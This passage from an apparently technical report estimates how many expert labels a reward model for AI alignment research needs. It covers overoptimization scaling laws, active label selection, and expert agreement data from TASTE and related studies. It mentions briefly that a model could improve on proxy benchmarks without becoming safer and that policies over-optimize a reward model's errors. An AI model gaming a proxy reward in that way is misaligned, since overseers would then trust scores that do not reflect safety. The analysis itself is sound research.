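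This covers wrong predictions about experiments that someone can run, such as the expert panels' errors in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, but not mistakes about what an experiment means. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes its benchmarks as only proxies for how a model would misbehave in real use, so a model could score better without becoming safer.

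Some mistakes are also too dangerous to correct this way. Griffin argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may lack tasks where researchers can safely wait for the outcome. If experts wrongly judge an advanced system safe, its behavior after release could reveal the mistake only once it has done serious harm.

Developers could instead estimate how often experts share mistakes from questions that have since been answered. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on completed research projects that are too recent to appear in the agents' training data. Experts who had not seen the results could judge the original proposals too, and their errors would give a direct estimate of c. The estimate would apply best to research with clear results, and c could be higher for questions that remain open.

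## How much each further label adds, and how much choosing labels saves

A developer choosing between a few thousand labels and tens of thousands needs to know how much the larger number would improve the policy. It also matters whether experts judge a random sample of outputs or the ones that would improve the reward model most. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly using chatbot answers judged by an AI model instead of people.

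### Gains against a known judge

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Because the large model could score any output, they could see when further optimization stopped improving quality by its standards. They measured how far a policy had drifted from its starting point by the KL divergence, K, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another. When they selected the best of several outputs, the true gain followed

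gain = √K × (α − β√K)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain at first rises with the square root of K, then levels off and falls as over-optimization sets in. With more labels it peaked higher and fell less, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count. They did notice a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models predicted the judge's choices little better than chance. Today's stronger models may need fewer.

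Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed the missing formula. With M comparisons and a permitted drift of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

with a natural logarithm. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer with few labels gains nothing by optimizing harder, and one who permits little drift gains nothing from more labels.

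The reasoning treats training as a search for the best output. Suppose that the true quality of possible outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the labels are the only guide to which outputs are good. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. If a fraction p of those is relevant to a given prompt, the policy has information about at most 2pM candidates on average, and it can do no better than pick the best of them. The best of N random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This number grows slowly because exceptional draws are rare. Allowing for the option of an output that nobody has compared, the limit is

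gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Drift imposes a separate limit of σ√(2K). Picking the best of N outputs corresponds to a drift of log N − (N − 1)/N, so a small K rules out a large N. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a developer can get within a constant factor of the combined limit, even with noisy labels, by comparing every pair in a small set of outputs. With 1,000 comparisons, the set would contain 44 outputs.

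To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It compared 300 pairs of answers for each of up to 1,000 chatbot prompts, which gave datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these datasets. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest true gain for each dataset size.

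For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M, and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √log M curve was significantly better than log M only for the two larger reward models. The test is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact curve. With log M, every tenfold increase in labels adds the same amount, while with √log M it adds a little less each time.

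Label noise did not change the pattern much. When the judge chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, 33.6% of its labels differed from its noiseless choices. The √log M curve still explained about 95% of the variation for the smallest reward model, although log M fitted very slightly better.

### What a hundred times more labels would buy

The table shows the limit √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) in units of σ, the spread of true quality, where p is the fraction of labelled outputs relevant to a given prompt.

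| Comparisons | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.47 | 3.26 | 3.90 |
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 3.90 | 4.45 |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 4.45 | 4.94 |

Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by 58% if p is 0.01, but by only 27% if p is 1. At the TASTE researchers' pace of six minutes per proposal, the larger set would take 20,000 hours of expert time instead of 200. The limit depends only on the product of p and M, so making each label relevant to ten times as many prompts raises it as much as collecting ten times as many labels. This favors starting with one narrow type of research.

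More labels also allow harder optimization. With p at 0.01, 1,000 comparisons support a drift of about 3.0, which corresponds to picking the best of about 56 outputs. With 100,000 comparisons, the supported drift rises to 7.6 and the number of outputs to about 5,400. Drift beyond these limits exposes the policy to the reward model's errors without any further gain.

Under the formula, the number of comparisons needed also depends on the required standard. With p at 0.01, making the average output after training as good as the best one in 50 before training takes at least 360 comparisons. Matching the best one in 1,000 takes at least 5,900, and matching the best one in 10,000 takes at least 50,000. The minimum rises almost in proportion to how rare the desired quality is. This could explain part of the disagreement between the first two views, since a few thousand labels might be enough to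 make competent plans routine but not outstanding ones.

These figures are illustrations, because nobody has measured p for research proposals. The formula also assumes that judging one output gives no information about the quality of the others. Real reward models generalize between outputs, so they could need fewer labels than the formula implies. But a developer is unlikely to reach the theoretical limit with a given dataset.

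In their experiment, Aouad and colleagues used no human preferences, did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, and fixed the pairs in advance. They added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A developer with 600 expert comparisons could spread them over hundreds of proposals. The reward model might then start out better and gain less from the next few thousand labels. Aouad and colleagues also found the peak gain by consulting the judge at every level of selection, and a developer would need extra expert labels to do the same.

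### An older bound on the reward model's error

Earlier theory concerns how accurately a developer can learn the judge's scores, rather than how much the policy can gain. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao assumed that an output's score is a weighted sum of d known features and that judges follow the Bradley-Terry formula. After n comparisons, the error on outputs like the labelled ones then shrinks in proportion to

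√(d/n)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. The policy's gain can still grow more slowly, because exceptional outputs are rare even when the scores are perfect.

The bound is too pessimistic to serve as an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 12,288 features for the largest version of GPT-3, on which WebGPT was based. WebGPT's reward model was useful even though it was trained on only about 16,000 comparisons, not many more than the number of features. Many features probably overlap or have nothing to do with quality, so a reward model has to learn about far fewer than d of them.

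Zhu and colleagues' other result may matter more for research. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, a policy that maximizes the estimated reward can fail, because the estimate may be far too high for outputs unlike those judges have seen. A cautious estimate, which lowers the score where there is little evidence, avoids this if the labels cover the kind of outputs a good policy would produce. Random sampling may not provide that coverage in alignment research, because good proposals are rare.

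### Choosing what experts judge

Active learning lets the reward model influence which outputs the experts judge. In the simplest case, where outputs differ in a single feature, the information from a comparison is

P(1 − P) × (difference in the feature)²

where P is the chance that the expert prefers the first output. P(1 − P) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. At 95% it is less than 0.05, so the comparison is worth less than a fifth as much. The second factor matters just as much. An expert choosing between two nearly identical plans is at about 50%, but the choice teaches the reward model almost nothing.

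Uncertainty sampling uses only the first factor:

1. Experts judge a small random batch of pairs, and developers train a reward model on the results.
2. The reward model predicts the expert's choice for every unlabelled pair.
3. Experts judge the pairs with predictions closest to 50%.
4. Developers retrain the reward model and return to step 2.

The weakness is that a prediction of 50% can have two causes. The reward model may not have learned which plan is better, or it may have learned correctly that they are equally good. Expert time helps in the first case but is mostly wasted in the second.

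An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained side by side, can separate the two. If half of them give plan A a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is 50% but they clearly disagree, and a label would show which half is wrong. If they all predict 50%, a label would change little. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a study from Google DeepMind, used this method as follows:

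1. The current policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. One shared language model reads the answers, and 100 small networks attached to it each predict which answer in a pair the judge would prefer. Every small network has a fixed random component, which keeps them from all learning the same thing.
3. The program calculates the variance of the 100 predictions for each pair and sends the pair with the highest variance to the judge.
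4. After 64 such choices, the program updates the reward model, the small networks and the policy.

For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

Experimental design chooses a batch as a whole, so that experts don't spend their time on ten versions of the same question. In its most common form, D-optimal design, the steps are:

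1. Describe each pair by the difference between its two outputs on every feature.
2. Keep a running total of the information about each feature and about combinations of features, in the form of a matrix.
3. Add the pair that most increases the determinant of this matrix, which is equivalent to shrinking the overall region of uncertainty the most.
4. Repeat until the batch is full.

Suppose past comparisons have provided 10 units of information about rigor and one about novelty. The determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. One more unit about rigor would raise it to 11, while one more about novelty would raise it to 20, so the method picks the comparison that tests novelty.

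Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that such designs can use labels on questions that are already settled. Suppose the reward model puts plan A ahead of plan B by 2 points, give or take 1.5, and plan C ahead of plan D by 0.2, give or take 0.6. A method that reduces the largest uncertainty would ask about A and B, although A is already safely ahead. Zhao and Jun's method subtracts the estimated lead from the margin of error, which gives −0.5 for A and B and 0.4 for C and D, and asks about the pair with the highest result, C and D.

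Zhao and Jun also construct a case where this makes a large difference, with d independent comparisons, one nearly tied with a gap of ε and the rest easy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the older method needs d/ε² labels because it gives every comparison as many as the hardest one needs, while their method needs d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. Real comparisons share many features, so a saving of this size is unlikely in practice.

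Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, go further and ask only about differences that matter for improving the policy. A developer may not need to know, for example, which of two poor proposals is worse. In their simplified model, the total shortfall after T queries grows no faster than T to the power (β + 1)/(β + 2), where β is a setting above zero. If β is 1, the upper limit on the average shortfall per query is proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of T, so halving that limit takes eight times as many queries.

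A developer can also choose which expert to ask. Liu and colleagues' survey describes models that give each judge a reliability score, which multiplies the quality difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. On a close call, a judge with twice the reliability score provides four times as much information. Many of these models assume that a judge is equally reliable on every topic, which is doubtful for alignment research, where an expert in interpretability may be a poor judge of a proposal on forecasting.

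### How many labels selection has saved

Google DeepMind's result is the most impressive for policies trained with a reward model. Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter policy on varied prompts, including writing, coding and science. A much larger reward model, trained on real human choices, supplied the preference labels in place of people. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional method that used 200,000.

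However, the conventional method collected all its comparisons on answers from the untrained policy, while Asghari and colleagues updated both the policy and the reward model throughout. They also changed the training rule to prevent a collapse in quality seen in earlier online methods. They credit both the continual updating and the choice of pairs with large gains, but do not give a separate figure for the choice of pairs. Ye and Benton already collected new assessments as the policy changed, so dividing their label counts by ten would count part of the saving twice.

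Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels with their method would match a billion with the conventional one. For the conventional method, this extends a curve fitted to at most 200,000 labels by a factor of 5,000. The projection has no practical bearing on expert labels, which will number in the thousands. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier research at two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

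Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, holding the prompts fixed and changing only the choice of pairs. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and an AI judge decided which was better. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model without a reward model, through direct preference optimization. The table shows the improvement on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

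| Selection rule | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be good | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same small and large model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, the two new rules for finding pairs with a large difference in quality did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than random selection did with six to twelve times as many (60,000). The saving was far smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 selected comparisons to match the full set without active selection, or about a third fewer. Picking the most uncertain pair improved the reward model by only 0.019 over random selection, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider meaningful.

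In the last row of the table, every comparison was between a weak model's answer and a strong model's. This produced the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. For a research reward model, an expert would learn little from ranking a small model's plan below a large model's, and the reward model might learn only to recognize which model wrote the plan.

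It is also unclear whether the successful rules would work as well on research. They selected from answers by 30 models of very different ability, while a research policy produces proposals of similar quality. Pairs with a large difference in quality would be rare, and the early reward model would have to be good enough to find them. There would be many pairs for the rule that selects close calls, but experts may disagree most about those pairs.

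Zhao and Jun's method for choosing comparisons to label produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods, when tested on human preferences that Bai and colleagues had collected for Anthropic. They trained the models on batches of 50 comparisons and averaged the accuracy over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually came close to Zhao and Jun's method. However, Zhao and Jun do not report how many labels their method saved, and they trained only the last layer of the reward model. When the reward models picked the best of eight answers, the method's advantage over some of the others was small enough to be due to chance.

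In one of their artificial tests, uncertainty sampling did much worse than random selection. The 40 hardest of 100 comparisons all depended on the same combination of features. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting those, so the labels provided little information about the other 60. Something similar could happen if a reward model's predictions were uncertain for all theoretical proposals for a single reason. Experts would keep judging theoretical proposals while the model's predictions about experiments stayed poor.

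Google claims by far the largest saving. According to *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a blog summary of Google's report, the company replaced about 100,000 crowdworker labels with 250 to 450 expert labels. Over five or six rounds, the experts labelled cases near the boundary between categories, where the model struggled. A 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts then improved by 55–65%, and some production systems used up to 10,000 times less data.

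Google cut the number of labels from 100,000 to a few hundred, a factor of at least 220, but it changed both the labellers and the cases they labelled. If crowdworkers misunderstood the categories, even a million of their labels might not have matched a few hundred from experts. The result supports paying for good judges, but it doesn't show how many labels a developer who was already going to use experts would save by choosing which cases to label. Sorting items into categories is also easier than ranking research.

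### Cases where selection did not help

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to decide which video clips people should compare. They tested this against choosing clips at random and got mixed results, with disagreement doing worse on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and thought a better one would estimate how much each answer would improve the reward model.

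Ye and Benton's test is more relevant here because their experts wrote assessments instead of choosing between pairs. They tried to pick the most useful examples for a reward model's grading instructions from a pool of about 100 outputs. One method had the reward model grade each output ten times and picked those with the most variable grades. Another picked the outputs that the reward model and the expert rated most differently relative to other answers to the same prompt. Neither method brought the reward model closer to the expert than random selection did. Results varied more between two sets of instructions written from the same examples than between the averages for the selection methods.

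The second method could not have saved expert time anyway, because the expert had to grade the whole pool before anyone could measure disagreement. Ye and Benton also tested selection only for grading instructions, which can hold five or ten full assessments at most. A fine-tuning set of thousands of assessments has more room for redundancy that selection could remove. Nobody has reported testing this with written assessments of research.

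### A range for the savings factor

For a research reward model, a savings factor between 1 and 3 is defensible, with 1.5 as the central value. A factor of 1 means no saving, which Ye and Benton found, as did Christiano and colleagues on some tasks. The central value comes from Melikidze and colleagues' test, the only one here that isolates the choice of pairs for a reward model and measures the saving in labels. Three is near the middle of the range that Asghari and colleagues give for earlier research. A factor of 5 would require the best of those results to hold for human experts. Melikidze and colleagues' saving of six to twelve times applies to fine-tuning without a reward model, and the larger savings reported by Google and by Asghari and colleagues also include the effects of other improvements.

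Choosing which pairs to label may save more labels in research than in chatbots because good proposals are rare. If an early reward model could double the share of good proposals that experts see, from 2% to 4%, the share of pairs with two good proposals would quadruple. But a model that can reliably pick out good proposals has already learned much of what the labels were meant to teach it. The model is worst at this in the first round, so experts may have to judge a nearly random sample then.

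Selection also depends on frequent updates. Asghari and colleagues updated their models after every 64 choices. Ten experts who each spent an hour per judgment would need most of a working day for each batch, and would have to be available whenever new questions were ready. Larger batches would mean fewer interruptions, but more of each batch would be selected using outdated information.

The factor applies only to training labels. Checks on the reward model need a random sample of the policy's outputs, because a sample of difficult cases would make the reward model look worse than it is. In Ye and Benton's lighter schedule for experiment plans, training took 6,000 assessments, and adequate checks would add about 2,000. Choosing which plans to label would cut the total from 8,000 to 6,000 if the factor is at its central value. With a factor of 3, the total would be 4,000, and the first batch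 would shrink from 3,000 assessments to 1,000, the smallest number Ye and Benton recommend for fine-tuning.

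## How noisy and slow expert judgments of alignment research are

To estimate what a given number of labels will cost, we also need to know how long each label takes and how often it is right. For alignment research, the best data on both come from TASTE. Baig and colleagues built it to test AI models, but they also recorded how ten researchers judged 135 proposals, how often the researchers agreed, and why they disagreed.

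### How the researchers judged proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team added some questions of their own and kept 45 in total as prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 80 new proposals, and several rounds of selection cut these to three. Each finished proposal was 200 to 250 words long and set out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

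The ten judges had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them judged each prompt's three proposals side by side. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, ranked the three with ties allowed, and wrote comments. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, once per prompt. Their instructions were to judge like a mentor choosing projects for two fellows, and to ignore how closely a proposal answered the prompt.

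The four judges then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair, and individually revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement only between judges who had not talked to each other, so one partner persuading the other could not by itself raise the measured agreement.

### What discussion changed

The table shows how often a judge's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched that of a judge from the other pair. The number of comparisons is in parentheses.

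| Judge's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| Any | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Judges' first judgments agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion alone did not increase agreement. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judges who still felt strongly confident after a discussion. Discussion may have helped them recognize which of their preferences had good reasons behind them, without improving the rest.

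The evidence that discussion helps is thin. With about 70 comparisons on each side, a rise from 59% to 68% could be chance. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 confident comparisons after discussion, and that researcher's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six who reported strong confidence reached about 75% on the remaining 28. Averaging two partners' first scores gave 57%, so if discussion helped, it did more than cancel out random differences.

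Agreement rose further, to 83%, when the judge had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but there were only 18 such comparisons. To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different prompts, using the judges' overall scores. This produced 166 pairs, which they cut to 92 so that no proposal appeared more than ten times.

The 77% estimate of human agreement on these 92 pairs depends on several choices. Removing a different set of surplus pairs would have given an estimate between 70% and 82%. Without the four most frequent proposals, the figure is about 70%. Baig and colleagues report 83% for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and four supplied none, so the benchmark reflects a few people's preferences more than the size of the panel suggests.

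### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
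| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and missing knowledge of earlier work account for 32%. More time, clearer writing or a literature search could prevent many of these. Different expectations and weights account for 44%, and more careful reading would prevent few of these. A developer could settle the weights by stating in the instructions how much novelty should count relative to tractability. That would make the labels more consistent, although the chosen weights might be wrong. Expectations about how a technique will behave are harder to standardize, and Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers only proposals from their own narrow areas.

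### How AI models compared

Fable 5 scored 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. The lowest of the 19 models scored 41%. Fable 5 scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting, so thinking longer seems to have helped it.

Fable 5 did much better on pairs of proposals for different prompts (69%) than on pairs for the same prompt (31%). When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, the same-prompt figure rose to 47%. The model often based its explanations on how well a proposal answered the prompt, which it had been instructed to ignore. There were only 18 same-prompt pairs, but a reward model has to make this kind of comparison during training.

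Baig and colleagues also tried adding examples to the models' instructions, giving them the researchers' scores and comments on 90 proposals from 30 other prompts alongside the grading rubric. Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, while Fable 5 stayed about level and Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. Most of these changes are within the margin of error. The explanations suggest that the models learned shallow rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked and how often that researcher gave a 3. Fine-tuning on thousands of labels might teach more, but a reward model could learn the same kind of rules, especially if one person supplied 40% of its labels.

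A low score on TASTE doesn't rule out good research judgment of other kinds. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that TASTE scores models against experts' preferences rather than results. In their own test, models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight machine learning tasks with measurable outcomes. On average, the best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempt's score with less than half the computing. But Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in TASTE, and the tasks gave quick, clear feedback, which alignment proposals often can't offer.

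### The time behind each label

Discussion added 60 minutes to the 90 minutes that each judge spent rating five prompts, for a total of two and a half hours. The 45 prompts made nine groups of five, with four judges each:

9 groups × 4 judges × 2.5 hours = 90 expert-hours

Of the 90 hours, 54 went to rating and 36 to discussion. That is about an hour for each of the 92 final pairs. The pairs reuse the same 50 proposals, so each proposal took about 1.8 hours. Only 18 of the pairs compare proposals for the same prompt, and a developer who wanted only those would have needed five hours for each.

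The 90 hours cover only scheduled time. They exclude the time researchers spent reading long instructions, and the time Baig and colleagues spent recruiting them, arranging the discussions, writing and checking prompts, and helping select the proposals. They also exclude judgments that never reached the benchmark. Four of the researchers judged proposals for another 24 prompts, but they agreed much less often, and Baig and colleagues left the results out. In another test, researchers compared AI-written proposals of about 500 words with human-written ones and with simpler AI-written ones. They agreed about 50% of the time, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the task needed more time and a discussion stage. Some of a developer's own labelling is likely to fail in the same way.

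Short reviews can also miss what a proposal lacks. In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Baig and colleagues attribute rankings like the 37th place partly to the limits of review under time pressure.

### From agreement to accuracy

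Agreement understates how often a single judge is right, because two judges can disagree when only one of them is wrong. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, such as the verdict of a very large panel of similar researchers. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two judges' chances of choosing it. If they err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

which rearranges to

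(2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1) = 2a − 1

If the judges are equally accurate and agree with probability a, each is right with probability q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. The first judgments in TASTE agreed 53% of the time, so each judge was right about 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% implies an accuracy of 80%, and 77% implies 87%.

The same formula shows how much noisy labels lower a model's score. If 87% of the labels in TASTE are right, a perfect judge would score 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 64%. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers.

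These figures are rough, partly because the sample is small. Even if all 370 first comparisons were independent, the margin of error on 53% would be five points either way. The true figure could be below 50%, in which case the judgments contain no detectable information, or it could be 58%, which implies an accuracy of 70%. For the 68% figure, the implied accuracy ranges from about 69% to 88%.

The judges also differed in accuracy. Baig and colleagues compared confident judgments with those of other judges, who may have had little confidence. If these other judges were right 62% of the time, the formula would put the confident judges' accuracy above 100%, which is impossible. The confident judgments must therefore have concerned pairs that were easier for everyone, so filtering for confidence selects easy questions as well as good judges.

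The formula also overstates average accuracy when some pairs are harder than others. If three quarters of the pairs were toss-ups, 53% agreement would mean that judges were right about 74% of the time on the remaining quarter and only 56% of the time overall. Finally, errors that experts share raise agreement without improving accuracy.

### Whether discussion and filtering pay for training

Every wrong label in a benchmark lowers a good model's score, so it makes sense to discard doubtful ones. Random errors do less harm in training, so discarding labels is harder to justify there, especially when each one took an expert's time.

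The information in a label is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)², where q is the probability that the judge is right. This is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. For equally accurate judges, it equals 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which two judges agree. A confident judgment after discussion scores 0.36, six times as much as a first judgment at 0.06. A majority vote of 11 judges who are each right 62% of the time is right about as often as one judge who is right 80% of the time.

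However, only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion came from strongly confident judges. Each figure in the table is the number of comparisons times the value of each comparison, divided by the hours spent. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratios matter.

| Labels used | Comparisons | Value of each | Expert-hours | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first judgments | 370 | 0.06 | 54 | 0.41 |
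| Confident first judgments | 76 | 0.18 | 54 | 0.25 |
| Confident judgments after discussion | 65 | 0.36 | 90 | 0.26 |

On these numbers, a developer would learn about 60% more per expert-hour by keeping every first judgment and skipping the discussions. But if the true agreement of first judgments were 51% instead of 53%, their value per hour would fall to 0.14, and discussion with filtering would be nearly twice as good. TASTE is too small to distinguish these two cases.

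Matching experts to topics could matter more than either. If judges had been strongly confident in all 353 comparisons after discussion, and equally accurate, the value per hour would have been 1.4. This is a best case, because some of the confidence came from easy pairs, and better matching can't make the hard pairs easy. It still suggests that a developer should first find out which proposals each expert can judge well.

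Filtering also changes what the reward model learns, because requiring a gap of two points removes close comparisons, and most comparisons between a trained policy's outputs are close. A developer could instead keep all the labels and give less weight to the less reliable ones.

Discussion may also help training because researchers explain their reasons aloud. Baig and colleagues used the transcripts only to study disagreements. For a reward model that learns from written assessments, as in Ye and Benton's experiments, the transcripts might be more useful than the revised scores, but nobody has tested this.

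### Judging arguments instead of proposals

Experts agree more on some conceptual questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques, each attacking the argument in one text on a subject such as AI safety, decision theory or ethics. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, 946 of them from Emery Cooper. They scored each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on six narrower questions, including how central the attacked claim was and how successfully the critique attacked it. A rating took 5 to 15 minutes when the text and the critique were both short.

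To test these ratings, four to six people independently rated the same 52 critiques, then discussed them in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours. Cooper and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of ratings on a scale where 0 means identical. The raters' average distances from the group's final ratings ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and from 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. The best model, GPT-5, had a distance of 0.17. This comparison is biased in the raters' favour because they helped set the final average. Still, only three large disagreements remained after the discussions. Most of the early ones had come from different readings of a text or different views on how much detail a critique needs.

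If four people attended both meetings throughout, the discussion took about 30 hours of expert time, or more than half an hour per critique. A second look by one person may take less time. When Cooper rechecked most of the ratings alone, before any discussion, the ratings' distance from the final average fell from 0.12 to 0.08. AI-written ratings were available during the check but seemed to help little. A second look might also catch some of the misreadings that caused 17% of disagreements in TASTE.

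Models also did better on this task than on TASTE. When GPT-5 ranked critiques of the same text, with mistakes weighted by the difference between the human scores, its error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. This may be partly because the critiques varied more in quality. Many of those written by AI models were weak, and the long ones by Cooper and colleagues were almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognizing the style.

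Cooper and colleagues also asked a narrower question. They chose to rate arguments because people can often agree that an objection is good while disagreeing about the conclusion. Similarly, an alignment researcher may find it easier to judge whether an objection damages a proposal than whether the proposal deserves four months of work. A developer could collect labels on objections and combine them, but would still have to decide how much each objection matters.

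### Judging research ideas in other fields

Experts in natural language processing also show low agreement when they judge research ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 researchers in the field to review ideas from people and from an AI system. The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, which took 32 minutes each on average. Si and colleagues then split the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of all ideas, and checked how often the other half's scores put an idea in the same group. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%, even though the comparison excluded the middle half of the ideas.

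These reviewers spent five times as long on each idea as the TASTE judges spent on each proposal, with little apparent benefit. But the ideas were longer, averaging about 1,100 words, and both groups spent between two and three minutes per 100 words. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether an expert who thinks longer about the same text would judge it better.

*Ideation Arena* (2026) found similar agreement in a much larger sample. Experts agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time on 3,888 pairs of AI-written research ideas that at least two of them had judged, with ties counting as half a vote for each side. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was about 0.60, which suggests a much stronger consensus and is hard to reconcile with the 56.8%. The votes still produced a ranking of the AI systems behind the ideas that hardly changed when half the experts were left out.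 Noisy votes can rank a few systems reliably because each system receives many of them, but a reward model has to rank individual ideas.

| Study | What people judged | Judges | Time per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues, first judgments | AI safety proposals | 10 | 6 minutes | 53% |
| Baig and colleagues, confident after discussion | AI safety proposals | 7 of the 10 | 10 minutes, including discussion | 68% |
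| Si and colleagues | Language processing ideas | 79 | 32 minutes | 56%, between half-panels |
| *Ideation Arena* | AI-written research ideas | – | – | 57% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Critiques of arguments | 6 | 5–15 minutes if short | No comparable percentage |

The experts in *IdeaScientist* agreed more, but the proposals they judged were probably easier to tell apart. If their scores followed a bell curve, the correlation of 0.56 between experts would mean that two experts agree on which proposal is better in about 69% of randomly chosen pairs.

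Even if experts agreed perfectly about which ideas were best, those ideas might not lead to good research. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from people and from an AI system, spending more than 100 hours on each idea. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from. On many measures, the human ideas now scored higher than the AI ones, reversing the original order. The original reviewers may have rewarded the wrong things, since their overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting an idea seemed (0.85) but hardly at all with its feasibility (0.10).

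### Reviewing finished papers

Experts agree more often when they review finished papers, which include results, than when they review ideas. On the measure Si and colleagues used for ideas, agreement was 66.0% for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for language model papers at the ICLR conference in 2024.

Such reviews take far longer. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) uses a working assumption of two hours for a proper review of a machine learning paper, which is close to Leike's estimate of three hours. At two hours each, the three reviews for every paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 took about 184,000 hours.

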